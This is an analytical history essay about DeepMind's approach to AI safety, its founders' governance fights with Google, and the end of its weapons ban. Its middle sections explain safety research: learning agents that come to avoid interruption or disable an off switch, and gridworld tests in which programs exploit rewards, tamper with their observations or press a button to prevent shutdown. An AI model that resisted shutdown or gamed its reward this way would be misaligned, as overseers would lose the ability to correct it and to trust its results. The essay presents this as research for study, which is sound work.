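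Musk again responded to the threat by trying to take charge. In January 2018 he and Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla so that it could keep up with Google. Around the same time Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board, begged Musk to "slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could. That December he wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he conceded that his attempt to stop one company from dominating AI may have had the opposite effect.

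### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis challenged Musk by email on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email, which was an exhibit in the trial. After congratulating Musk on landing a rocket, Hassabis objected to interviews in which Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI. He wrote that openness was no panacea that would "magically solve the safety problem", and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. (The Digitpatrox article misquotes "the safety problem" as "the AI problem".) He linked to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

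Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever summarized the post's argument that if AI improves itself very quickly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough computers to build an unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing its research was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

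Hassabis wrote privately, to someone who already knew his views, so he was probably not trying to improve his public image. But the argument also suited him commercially, because a rival that gave away its research could destroy DeepMind's lead. He wrote it more than five years after the founding, so it can't show what he thought in 2010.

It does fit a plan that Tallinn described to Manifold in 2026. He said Hassabis intended for a while to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use it to make the situation safer. A laboratory two years ahead could spend most of that time on safety, but one only two months ahead would have to carry on or let someone else finish first. Tallinn thinks the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and Musk's xAI, had nearly caught up.

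Tallinn, a former director of DeepMind, is well placed to know about such a plan, which resembles Legg's 2009 proposal to leave most of the safety work until a design showed promise. But he was speaking fifteen years after he met Hassabis and did not say when he first heard of the plan. If Hassabis told him in 2011, safety was part of the company's strategy within a year or so of its founding. He could equally have heard of it after the sale, when Hassabis would have needed Google's agreement to stop.

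## The "solve intelligence" mission and safety work in the early years

Tallinn later said that Hassabis planned to build a lead in AI first and then use it to make the situation safer. A company with that plan might publish nothing on safety for years, but its founders would probably mention the danger in private documents, and they would have to hire some people to prepare for the second stage.

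### The wording of the mission

DeepMind's best-known slogan is to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hodson wrote in 2019 that the mission statement was the same as in 2010. McDowell reports that at Stanford in 2026, Hassabis described the same two steps when recalling his first pitches and added, "But we really meant it." Both accounts come long after the founding, and it is hard to find a dated use of the slogan from before the sale to Google.

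When news of the sale broke in January 2014, journalists quoted from DeepMind's website, which was little more than a single page. The company said it built "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and listed simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial applications. The quoted passage mentioned neither the slogan nor safety. This omission proves little, because the likely readers were customers and recruits who would not have expected a discussion of extinction risk. The plan to make games was real. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched out a business in which games would pay for the research.

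After the sale, Hassabis used the slogan in public. According to IBTimes UK, he told a Google Zeitgeist event that DeepMind was "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". In his conversations with Mallaby, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. Apollo was the more comfortable comparison for Google's guests because, unlike the Manhattan Project, it did not produce a weapon.

The second half of the slogan varied more than Hodson suggests. An undated post on the blog razcle gives the mission as "solve intelligence, use it to make the world a better place". In this version the company at least promises to use AGI well, whereas "everything else" is only a claim about how much AGI could do.

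Both versions assume that whoever solves intelligence will then be able to use it, which Yudkowsky doubted. A founder who shared that doubt could reply that nobody has solved intelligence until they can control it, which would make safety part of the first step. But a listener who had never heard of AGI risk would not have guessed this from the slogan.

The words "safety" and "responsibly" appear in later descriptions of the company. Google DeepMind has written of its "holistic approach to responsibility and safety" in a text that must date from after April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain and took its present name. Its current home page, *Google DeepMind*, describes the company as "committed to solving intelligence" and also carries the line "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Hodson found only the old slogan about solving intelligence in 2019, so DeepMind probably added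 the new words to its official mission after that, though it may have used them elsewhere earlier. By 2023 every large AI company was promising to be responsible, so the change is weak evidence of what the founders wanted in 2010.

### The first business plan

Suleyman has said in later interviews that safety and ethics were part of DeepMind's first business plan. If so, the plan would be the best evidence that safety was a founding purpose, because it would date from before the company had a reputation to protect. But no copy seems to be public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed many private documents that mention DeepMind, but the best-known ones are emails from 2015 and later, and DeepMind's competitors wrote most of them.

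Hassabis remembers the same plan as two steps, with no mention of safety. He and Suleyman could both be right, since a business plan can contain both a slogan and a promise about safety. But Suleyman has also told the story of the founding without the promise. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, he traced his interest in technology to the failed Copenhagen climate talks of 2009, where he was helping to coordinate researchers and charities. Meanwhile Facebook, only a few years old, had gathered what he remembered as about a hundred million monthly users. He concluded that technology would be the most important thing to happen in his lifetime.

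Suleyman then went to lunchtime seminars at the Gatsby Unit, where Hassabis introduced him to Legg. Legg's definition of intelligence first made Suleyman optimistic about AI, because it turned a vague question into an engineering problem and offered a way to measure progress. He told Hoffman that his motivation all along was to "make the world a better place". He did not mention fear of AGI as a reason for joining. He discussed safety only when Hoffman asked about it, and then talked about oversight boards, ethical charters and the terms of the sale to Google.

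In the same interview, Suleyman said he had been a committed "effective altruist" as a student at Oxford. He left Oxford in about 2003, but the name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. He presumably meant that he already held similar views, which may well be true. Still, he was using a later term for his past, and he could have done the same when he remembered "safety" in a plan from 2010.

Another of Suleyman's memories supports his account. In a 2023 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had attended the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in 2011, which he thought might have been the first proper conference on AGI safety. At the end, people passed round a scrappy sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AGI. This is also a recollection, but of an event that other people attended. If it is accurate, Suleyman was curious enough about AGI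 risk to spend a day on it soon after the company's founding, and a sentence about safety in the business plan would not be surprising.

Even the plan might not settle much unless it set aside money for safety research or described a point at which the company would slow down.

### Legg's talks with applicants

Legg regularly raised AGI risk in job interviews, which is the clearest sign that safety had some place in the company's daily life. He has said he did this to test whether people could think beyond the current technology. TIME reports that he also wanted applicants to know what they were getting into. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future.

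Ibrahim, the only applicant TIME names, is not an early example. She joined in April 2018, according to DeepMind (2019), an announcement of leadership changes, and AGI risk was already a familiar subject by then. Legg gives no dates for the other conversations, but he probably began them much earlier, because he remembers many people finding the subject absurd, a reaction more typical of 2011 than of 2018.

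These talks may have affected who worked at DeepMind, though they did not commit the company to anything. Someone who thought AGI was nonsense would probably have gone elsewhere. Legg later started an internal group for employees interested in AGI, which by 2023 had about 600 members, a quarter of the staff. He described them as people "who are passionate about AGI", which sounds more like excitement than worry.

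Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival, including AGI, visited DeepMind nearly every week for years. Ord had no power to stop any of the company's work, and Suleyman did not consider the visits a practical form of oversight. He was also not sure how much effect they had.

### Secrecy

DeepMind told outsiders little about its work in its first years. Fear of AGI could explain this secrecy, since reckless people might copy research that was shared, and Hassabis made a similar argument to Musk in January 2016. But most start-ups are secretive anyway, to keep competitors from copying them.

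DeepMind's later publications help to separate these explanations. In December 2013 its researchers described the Atari program in enough detail for others to build their own versions, and they released code with the fuller paper in 2015. The program was the company's biggest step so far towards general learning, so if secrecy had been a precaution against AGI, DeepMind would have had most reason to withhold this work. It had been discreet about its plans but fairly open about its methods, which makes sense for a company that wanted to attract academics but is nearly the opposite of what a precaution would require.

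DeepMind later became more restrictive about publishing. Hodson found in 2019 that some researchers needed several layers of approval before submitting a paper, and that the company was anxious not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. A company could worry about the public's reaction without believing that AGI is dangerous.

### From handwritten digits to Go

One of DeepMind's early successes was a program that learned to recognise handwritten digits. In 2010 engineers usually specified by hand which lines and edges a program should look for in an image. Suleyman told Greylock that he watched a video in which a smudge gradually became a sharp number seven as the program learned its own representation of the digit.

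DeepMind's researchers then combined this kind of learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, which scored many points with little effort. Suleyman, who had not known the trick, called this kind of discovery "the holy grail".

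The tunnel might have concerned a safety researcher. In Breakout, the score measures exactly what the player wants, so a surprising way to raise it is welcome. But when a score only roughly measures what people want, a program can raise it by doing something useless or harmful.

AlphaGo, the next famous program, first learned from about 150,000 games by human experts and then played millions more against copies of itself. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, too many to search, so AlphaGo had to learn which moves were worth considering. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

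The company grew quickly over the same years, and its first technical work on safety came late:

| Period | Capability work | Published safety research | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Learning to recognise handwritten digits | None known | Small, on early funding of about £2 million (Hodson) |
| 2013 | Atari program | None known | Not reported |
| 2014–2015 | Full Atari results in the journal Nature | None known | Over 100 research scientists at some point after the sale (IBTimes UK) |
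| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | About 400 staff by January 2017 (NZEDGE) |
| 2017 | A stronger AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion | Learning from human preferences; *AI Safety Gridworlds* | £200 million spent on staff in the year (Hodson) |

The figure of 400 comes from *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, NZEDGE's summary of a Business Insider profile. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, which Google covered, so money was no longer an obstacle to safety work.

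### What the founders said in public, 2014 to 2016

AGI risk became widely known before DeepMind had published anything on it. In October 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December Stephen Hawking warned that it could end the human race. In January 2015 DeepMind's three founders signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to start, and was mild enough that many researchers who did not fear human extinction also signed it.

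When Nature published the Atari results in February 2015, Hassabis told reporters that there were risks to bear in mind, but that any technology people needed to worry about was decades away. Legg, his chief scientist, still thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, only thirteen years later. Hassabis may have disagreed with Legg, or he may have chosen to give one of the more reassuring views within the company. In a private email to Musk eleven months later, he was less relaxed.

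Suleyman went further that June at a Bloomberg conference on AI, complaining that talk of existential risk had distracted people from the core ethics and safety issues and "completely overshadowed the debate". According to Business Insider's *Google* (2015), he described AI as a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", and compared it with washing machines and tractors. He added, "We're building them to empower humanity and not to destroy us." When asked about the ethics board that Google had agreed to, he would not name its members.

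Suleyman's comparison with a washing machine fits the AI of 2015 well enough, but it doesn't fit DeepMind's goal. The reason to build AGI was that it would be able to do things its makers could not, and nobody in 2015 knew how to limit such a machine. Suleyman was either talking only about the programs of the time or assuming that someone would solve the problem before AGI arrived.

He also used "safety" to mean something other than existential risk, since he said that one was distracting people from the other. This matters for his claim about the business plan, because even if the plan included the word "safety", he may have meant building reliable products and using them fairly, while Legg would have read it as a reference to extinction.

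Suleyman held the same view in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been a "seismic distraction". He said such talk was premature even in 2020 because it put off the people in government he wanted to persuade. His calm in 2015 was therefore partly tactical. It was probably also sincere, since he said in the same interview that he saw no evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion, though he put the chance of some existential threat within about a decade above zero.

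### The first technical papers

DeepMind's first well-known paper on AGI risk, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, appeared in June 2016, three months after the match with Lee Sedol. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They studied what happens when people repeatedly stop a machine while it is still learning.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings less reward and stay indoors even on dry days. A more capable machine might learn to avoid the person or disable the switch.

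Whether this happens depends on how the machine learns. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and both move that estimate towards a target after every step:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × (the highest Q of any action available next).
- Sarsa's target is r + γ × (the Q of the action that actually comes next).

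Here r is the reward the machine has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards.

Suppose that sorting boxes earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching one earns 1, but a person interrupts half of the trips, which then earn 0. Assume also that γ is 1 and the walk outside earns no reward. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, so it values going outside at (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the robot stays inside. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, which is still to fetch a box, so it values the trip at 1. The robot therefore keeps going out, as though nobody would ever interrupt it.

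Orseau and Armstrong called a learner "safely interruptible" if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to prefer. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it but gains it with a small change. They also showed how to give the property to an idealised general learner of the kind Legg had studied for his doctorate.

The two men had produced a set of proofs about learning rules, although NZEDGE describes the work as developing a "big red button", their phrase for the switch, which journalists liked. The proofs cover a machine that learns from being stopped, but not one that works out in advance that a switch exists and that someone might use it, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

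Jan Leike, who had studied under Legg's former supervisor Marcus Hutter, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind in 2016 to work mainly on safety. They seem to have been among the first researchers there to do so, though someone less visible may have worked on safety before them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, was the field's first widely read list of practical research problems, and none of its authors worked at DeepMind.

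In 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI published a joint paper on how a machine could learn a goal that nobody can easily write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the first program's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* lists Leike, Legg and Dario Amodei, who was by then at OpenAI, among the authors.

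*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike, Krakovna, Orseau, Legg and four colleagues published that November, turned worries about AGI into tests that any researcher could run. It consists of eight small worlds made of squares, in which a program moves up, down, left or right. Four of them set these problems:

- In a boat race, the program earns a reward whenever it crosses certain squares in the right direction. It can collect the reward by going back and forth over one square without ever finishing a lap.
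- In a garden, the program should water tomatoes. It can instead step on a square that makes every tomato look watered, as if it had put a bucket over its head.
- In a corridor, a person may stop the program, which can press a button to prevent this.
- In a field with lava, the program learns its way on one map and then has to cross another on which the lava has moved.

In worlds such as the first three, the program receives a reward, while the researchers also keep a hidden score that measures what they actually want. A program that earns a high reward and a low hidden score has found a loophole. In the lava world the reward is correct, and the test is whether the program copes with something new. The researchers tested two of the strongest learning programs of the day, and neither handled the eight worlds satisfactorily. This showed that more skilful learning did not by itself solve the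 problems that people worried about AGI had described in theory, though programs moving around a grid of at most a hundred squares were not shown to be dangerous.

DeepMind's safety researchers today include Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. In an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, they argue that developers should keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception.

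### Neglect, or waiting for something to study

Nearly six years passed between DeepMind's incorporation and *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A critic can reasonably call this neglect, since one founder thought AGI might kill everyone, yet the company hired experts in almost every branch of machine learning before it built a safety team. That team was small at first. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight authors, and if all of them had worked on safety full time, they would have made up 2% of the 400 people DeepMind employed at the start of the year the paper was published.

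Legg's defence would be the "chicken and egg" problem he described in 2011, that nobody can make a machine safe before understanding how it works. In 2023, Suleyman said that people inside the laboratories who care about safety generally believe they can make progress only by building the systems themselves. He was running an AI company at the time, so this belief served his interests, as it had served Legg's.

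The two papers of 2017 support this defence. The gridworlds were simple enough to build in 2010, but there were no strong general learners to test in them then. The work on human preferences also depended on methods that DeepMind and others had developed since 2013. In 2023 Legg told TIME that later research had dealt with many of the difficulties early theorists foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values. He put the chance of a solution by 2028 at 70%. If he is right, a large safety team in 2010 might have spent years on problems that later systems made easier.

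*Safely Interruptible Agents* fits this defence much less well. Two of the algorithms it analyses, Q-learning and Sarsa, date from 1989 and 1994, and Orseau and Armstrong's results are proofs that required neither an Atari program nor a powerful computer. A mathematician joining DeepMind in 2011 could have started on the same question, and Legg was well qualified to supervise the work.

The defence also explains the first half of the delay better than the second. DeepMind had a working general learner by the end of 2013 and Google's money from early 2014, but its first safety paper took another two and a half years. Slow research and a shortage of people to hire excuse some of that time. But Legg had proposed in 2009 to turn to safety once a design began to make serious progress, and DeepMind didn't do that after Atari or AlphaGo. It added a small safety team under Legg and went on expanding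 everything else. This looks more like one founder's long-standing interest, which the company could finally afford to fund, than the second stage of a plan.

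## The safety terms of the 2014 sale to Google

DeepMind could afford a safety team because its founders had sold the company to Google. Before they signed, they asked Google to accept limits on what it could do with their technology, and they spent much of the next seven years trying to strengthen those limits. Hassabis had risked nothing by warning a worried investor about AGI, but anything he asked of Google put money, time or goodwill at risk because Google could refuse.

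### Why Hassabis gave up independence

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. He believed independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article that draws on conversations with more than 80 people.

Hassabis changed his mind after large technology companies began bidding for AI researchers in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students had trained a neural network to recognise common objects with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. The three then auctioned themselves. DeepMind made an offer but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. DeepMind had started with about £2 million, so Hassabis had good reason to fear that richer companies would hire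 his staff away. He decided he had no choice but to sell.

Hodson disagrees, and writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. Perhaps it had enough money to carry on but not enough to compete for the best people. In that case DeepMind could have stayed independent, but it would have worked more slowly and lost some valued researchers. A founder who cared above all about keeping AGI out of a corporation's hands might have accepted that. Hassabis could reply that a laboratory without its best researchers would not be the one to build AGI, so its good intentions would not protect anyone.

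Either way, he gave up the protection he had told his staff was the best one, and a contract had to replace it.

### What Google agreed to

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted on two conditions. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology.

Other accounts describe the first condition as a ban on weapons and surveillance. Unlike a ban on military use, this would allow software that plans routes for an army's lorries but would stop a police force from using the technology to track protesters. The contract is not public, so it is hard to say which version is right.

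On either reading, the ban dealt with people who might misuse a program that worked as intended, and it would have applied to ordinary software. It did not address the risk of a machine that nobody could control, which the board was supposed to handle.

Hodson gives the most detailed description of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, and Google could not take over the intellectual property unilaterally. The source insisted that the agreement was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and possibly most dangerous technology.

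An agreement like this depends heavily on who decides whether a machine counts as AGI. Google's Gemini models can now do several things on Hodson's list of what an AGI would do, such as read physics papers and write fiction, but Google sells them as ordinary products. If the board's authority begins only when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived, the owner can delay that authority for a long time by calling each new system a better version of the last.

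The agreement also covered only the technology. Google still paid the salaries and supplied the computers, so it could cut the budget of people working on an invention it couldn't seize, or offer them better jobs elsewhere in the business.

### Facebook's offer

Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept their conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million, according to Metz and colleagues. If that is right, the founders gave up some of their own money for the safety terms. No one has shown that they made a similar sacrifice when they talked about AGI risk earlier.

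The article gives no figure for Facebook's offer, so it is hard to say how much the founders gave up. According to reports from the time of the sale, Facebook had ended the talks in 2013. The talks may have ended because of the conditions, which would fit the later account. But if they ended for another reason, the founders had no higher offer to refuse when they signed with Google in January 2014.

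Google had other attractions. Hodson notes that Larry Page's father had studied neural networks and that Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. DeepMind would operate as a separate entity and could use Google's computers. Zuckerberg was only beginning to build an AI laboratory and hired the researcher Yann LeCun to run it. A founder with no interest in safety could easily have preferred Google for these reasons, even for less money. The founders also turned down Musk, the bidder who talked most about the danger, though he may not have been able to raise the money.

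Of the two conditions, the military ban is the clearer sign that the founders acted on principle. The board would have helped them keep control of their life's work, whatever they thought about AGI risk, while the ban gave them no extra power and closed off a source of income. However, the principle behind the ban has more to do with war and human rights than with extinction.

### The meeting at SpaceX

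The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer version of the New York Times article, names some of the attendees. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the company's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended from Google. Musk also attended, along with Reid Hoffman, the investor who later interviewed Suleyman for Greylock, and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who often visited DeepMind.

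The founders said they were pressing ahead with the technology and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause a surge of disinformation and destroy a great many jobs, and that the public would blame Google. He wanted Google to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work, through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

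The part of the meeting that people remember was therefore about disinformation and jobs, even though the founders had asked for the board to oversee AGI. Suleyman's choice of subject is not surprising, because he had complained two months earlier that talk of existential risk was overshadowing more immediate problems. The founders may have said more about AGI than was reported, but no account of the meeting describes the board deciding anything about it, such as which experiments DeepMind should avoid or who would judge when a system had become dangerous.

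The board never met again. Musk and Page had quarrelled about AI at Musk's birthday party about a month before the meeting, and by December both Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. Google would have had an obvious reason not to invite them back, since they would have seen DeepMind's plans while backing a rival. The founders had looked for outsiders who understood AGI and had no stake in Google, but very few people fitted that description in 2015, and some of them wanted to have their own laboratory.

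Hodson and Mallaby describe very different boards. In Mallaby's account, the board was made up of outsiders, founders and Google executives, and it collapsed after the SpaceX meeting. Hodson wrote in 2019 that the Ethics Board still existed and that its membership was secret. A second anonymous source told him that all three founders sat on it. Hodson's article gives no sign that the board had been idle for more than three years.

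The two accounts may describe different sides of the same arrangement. The board's main power concerned a machine that did not exist yet, so the Review Agreement could have remained in force even while the board was not meeting. Hodson's sources may have described the founders' legal rights, while Mallaby's recalled what had happened in practice. The founders may also have kept their seats on a smaller panel after the outsiders left. But if the founders were the only active members, the board was hardly independent, and the public would have had to rely on the founders' good judgement.

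### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders tried to get a stronger arrangement. Mallaby describes this effort, code-named Project Mario. They proposed a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent.

On a simple majority vote, DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed at least two of the independent members to reach the five votes required to win. The independent members could also have joined Alphabet to overrule the founders by six votes to three. A founder who wanted only to be left alone would not have designed such a board if he had a free choice.

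But Google already owned DeepMind completely, so the founders did not have a free choice. A third of the votes on a new board would have given them more formal power than they had. The proposal is therefore consistent with a wish for control as well as a concern for safety. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if the founders had proposed a board without seats for themselves.

They also prepared to leave. In Mallaby's account, the plan was to raise $5 billion and set up on their own, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Some arithmetic suggests what that money could have bought:

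| Year | DeepMind's loss | How long $5 billion would have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £282 million, or about $360 million | Almost 14 years |
| 2019 | £477 million, or about $660 million | About seven and a half years |

The real figure would have been lower, because DeepMind would have lost its income from other Alphabet companies, which was £54 million in 2017 by Hodson's count. The founders would also have had to find new computers and build new programs, because Google owned what DeepMind had made and they could have taken nothing with them except the people who followed.

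That was still a serious threat. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Leaving would probably have cost the founders a lot of money, too. In 2019 they were still waiting for part of their money from the sale, and Hodson put the value of Hassabis's shares at around £100 million. A source told him that Alphabet had delayed the payment by two years.

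When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and share awards, along with those of their staff, and the founders stayed, according to ABS News Service. They had asked for a board and accepted a pay rise, which counts against the view that they were acting purely on principle. But they kept asking for more independence, and Mallaby describes agreements in 2017 and 2018 that would have given it to DeepMind, both of which fell through.

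The talks ended in April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article about a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, says that one of the founders' last ideas was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind. Publicly, DeepMind said only that it had "explored different structures" and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

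The nonprofit plan went further than the proposed board because it limited the founders' own gains. A nonprofit cannot pay its profits to owners, so the founders could not have become immensely rich from shares in a successful AGI company. They had already made fortunes from the sale, which made that limit easier to offer.

From then on, a Google committee called the Advanced Technology Review Council was to oversee DeepMind's work. The four boards that people have described since 2014 differ mainly in who could outvote whom:

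| Board | Members | Could others outvote the founders? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Board, as Hodson describes it | All three founders, and perhaps others | Unknown |
| Board that met at SpaceX in 2015 | Founders, Google executives and outsiders | Probably, but no vote is on record |
| Project Mario | Three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, three independent | Yes, by six to three |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Mostly senior Google executives | Yes |

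Google's refusal is understandable. It paid for almost everything, and its executives kept saying its future lay in AI. The closer DeepMind came to building AGI, the more Google would lose by handing it to somebody else. The founders had the most power to set terms before January 2014, when Google did not yet own DeepMind and another company wanted to buy it. Either the Review Agreement the barristers drafted did not oblige Google to hold a second meeting, or the founders did not enforce it.

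### Oversight of the founders themselves

Suleyman pushed hard for outsiders to have power over Google but seems to have been less keen on being subject to it himself. Mike Bracken, a member of the review panel for DeepMind's hospital work, asked him whether the panel would have the same powers as a company's non-executive directors. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight.

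DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended the panel as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and owed no duty of confidentiality. This openness is an advantage over a secret board, but members who can only complain in public can't stop anything. At about the same time, the founders were asking Google to accept a board it could not control.

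The hospital work also showed that a founder's promise did little to constrain Google. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patients' data with Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health division would become part of Google, and gave the hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products just because the hospital app had become a Google service. But the panel had not prevented the takeover, and Hodson asked whether Google would apply the same logic to DeepMind's work on AGI. That work at least had the Review Agreement to protect it.

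Suleyman left DeepMind at the end of 2019, while the negotiations were still going on. The plan lost its main supporter, since he had been the strongest advocate of outside oversight among DeepMind's leaders. He went to work for Google, so his departure was not a protest against its control. He still believes in oversight. In September 2026 he called on rival laboratories to tell third parties how capable their models were, asking the whole industry for roughly what he had failed to get inside DeepMind.

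### "Safety isn't about governance structures"

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis later drew the opposite lesson, concluding that "Safety isn't about governance structures" and that having a say in the important decisions mattered more.

There is a case for the view that safety depends on what the people in the laboratory want and on whether their leader can persuade the owner. The ethics board had impressive members and achieved nothing. OpenAI's directors had much more power on paper, and in November 2023 they dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Within five days, pressure from investors and employees' threats to quit had forced them to back down, as ABS News Service recounts. A board can vote to stop a project, but staff who want to continue may take the work elsewhere.

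But Hassabis reached this conclusion after spending years trying and failing to get a governance structure, and people naturally play down the value of something they could not have. His conclusion also leaves the public relying only on his own influence, which lasts only as long as DeepMind's owner wants to listen to him.

Hassabis's influence became less certain in August 2026, when he gave up running DeepMind. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and "help influence what is to come". As chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, he may still take part in decisions, perhaps at a higher level than before. An employee told Fortune (2026) that colleagues had very mixed views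 about the change, and some wondered whether he would eventually leave altogether.

In a second article, Fortune (2026) reported that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that London remained central and that DeepMind kept its autonomy in research. Later that month, Google decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, closer to its lobbyists. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some employees worried the team would find it harder to identify risks in new models. A governance structure with legal force might have made such a move difficult, but DeepMind did not have one.

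Hassabis does not seem to have given up on governance altogether. In July 2026 he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). This is consistent with his verdict if he thinks rules work only when they bind every company. A DeepMind board could slow only DeepMind, while common standards could in principle apply to OpenAI as well. That would be a better argument than the one he gave Mallaby, because it explains why a structure inside one company might fail without implying that structures do not matter.

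### The end of the weapons ban

For a few years the ban on military use looked more secure than the ethics board. In 2018 the three founders and DeepMind itself signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In the same year Google published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. For a while all of Google had rules similar to those DeepMind's founders had asked for in 2014.

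Google dropped the list in February 2025. Hassabis announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post he wrote with fellow executive James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". The post does not mention weapons. It replaces the prohibitions with a promise to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks", and to respect international law and human rights.

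A rule and a weighing of benefits can lead to different decisions. Suppose an allied army wants software to pick targets for its missiles, and the software would probably shorten a war. Google would have refused under the old list, because the software was for a weapon. Under the new test, it has to estimate how many people the software would save and how many it would kill, and it may well conclude that it should build it. A blanket ban can stop a democracy from defending itself, so the new approach is not obviously worse. But it lets Google decide case by case while it stands to earn money from the contract.

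When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the promise of 2014, he answered, "No, I don't think so." He said the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also said that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental point had always been to weigh benefits against harms. A more dangerous world is a serious reason for changing a policy, but the claim that the principles are unchanged is hard to accept, because the old principles listed things Google would not do, and the founders' condition of 2014 ruled out military use whatever the benefits.

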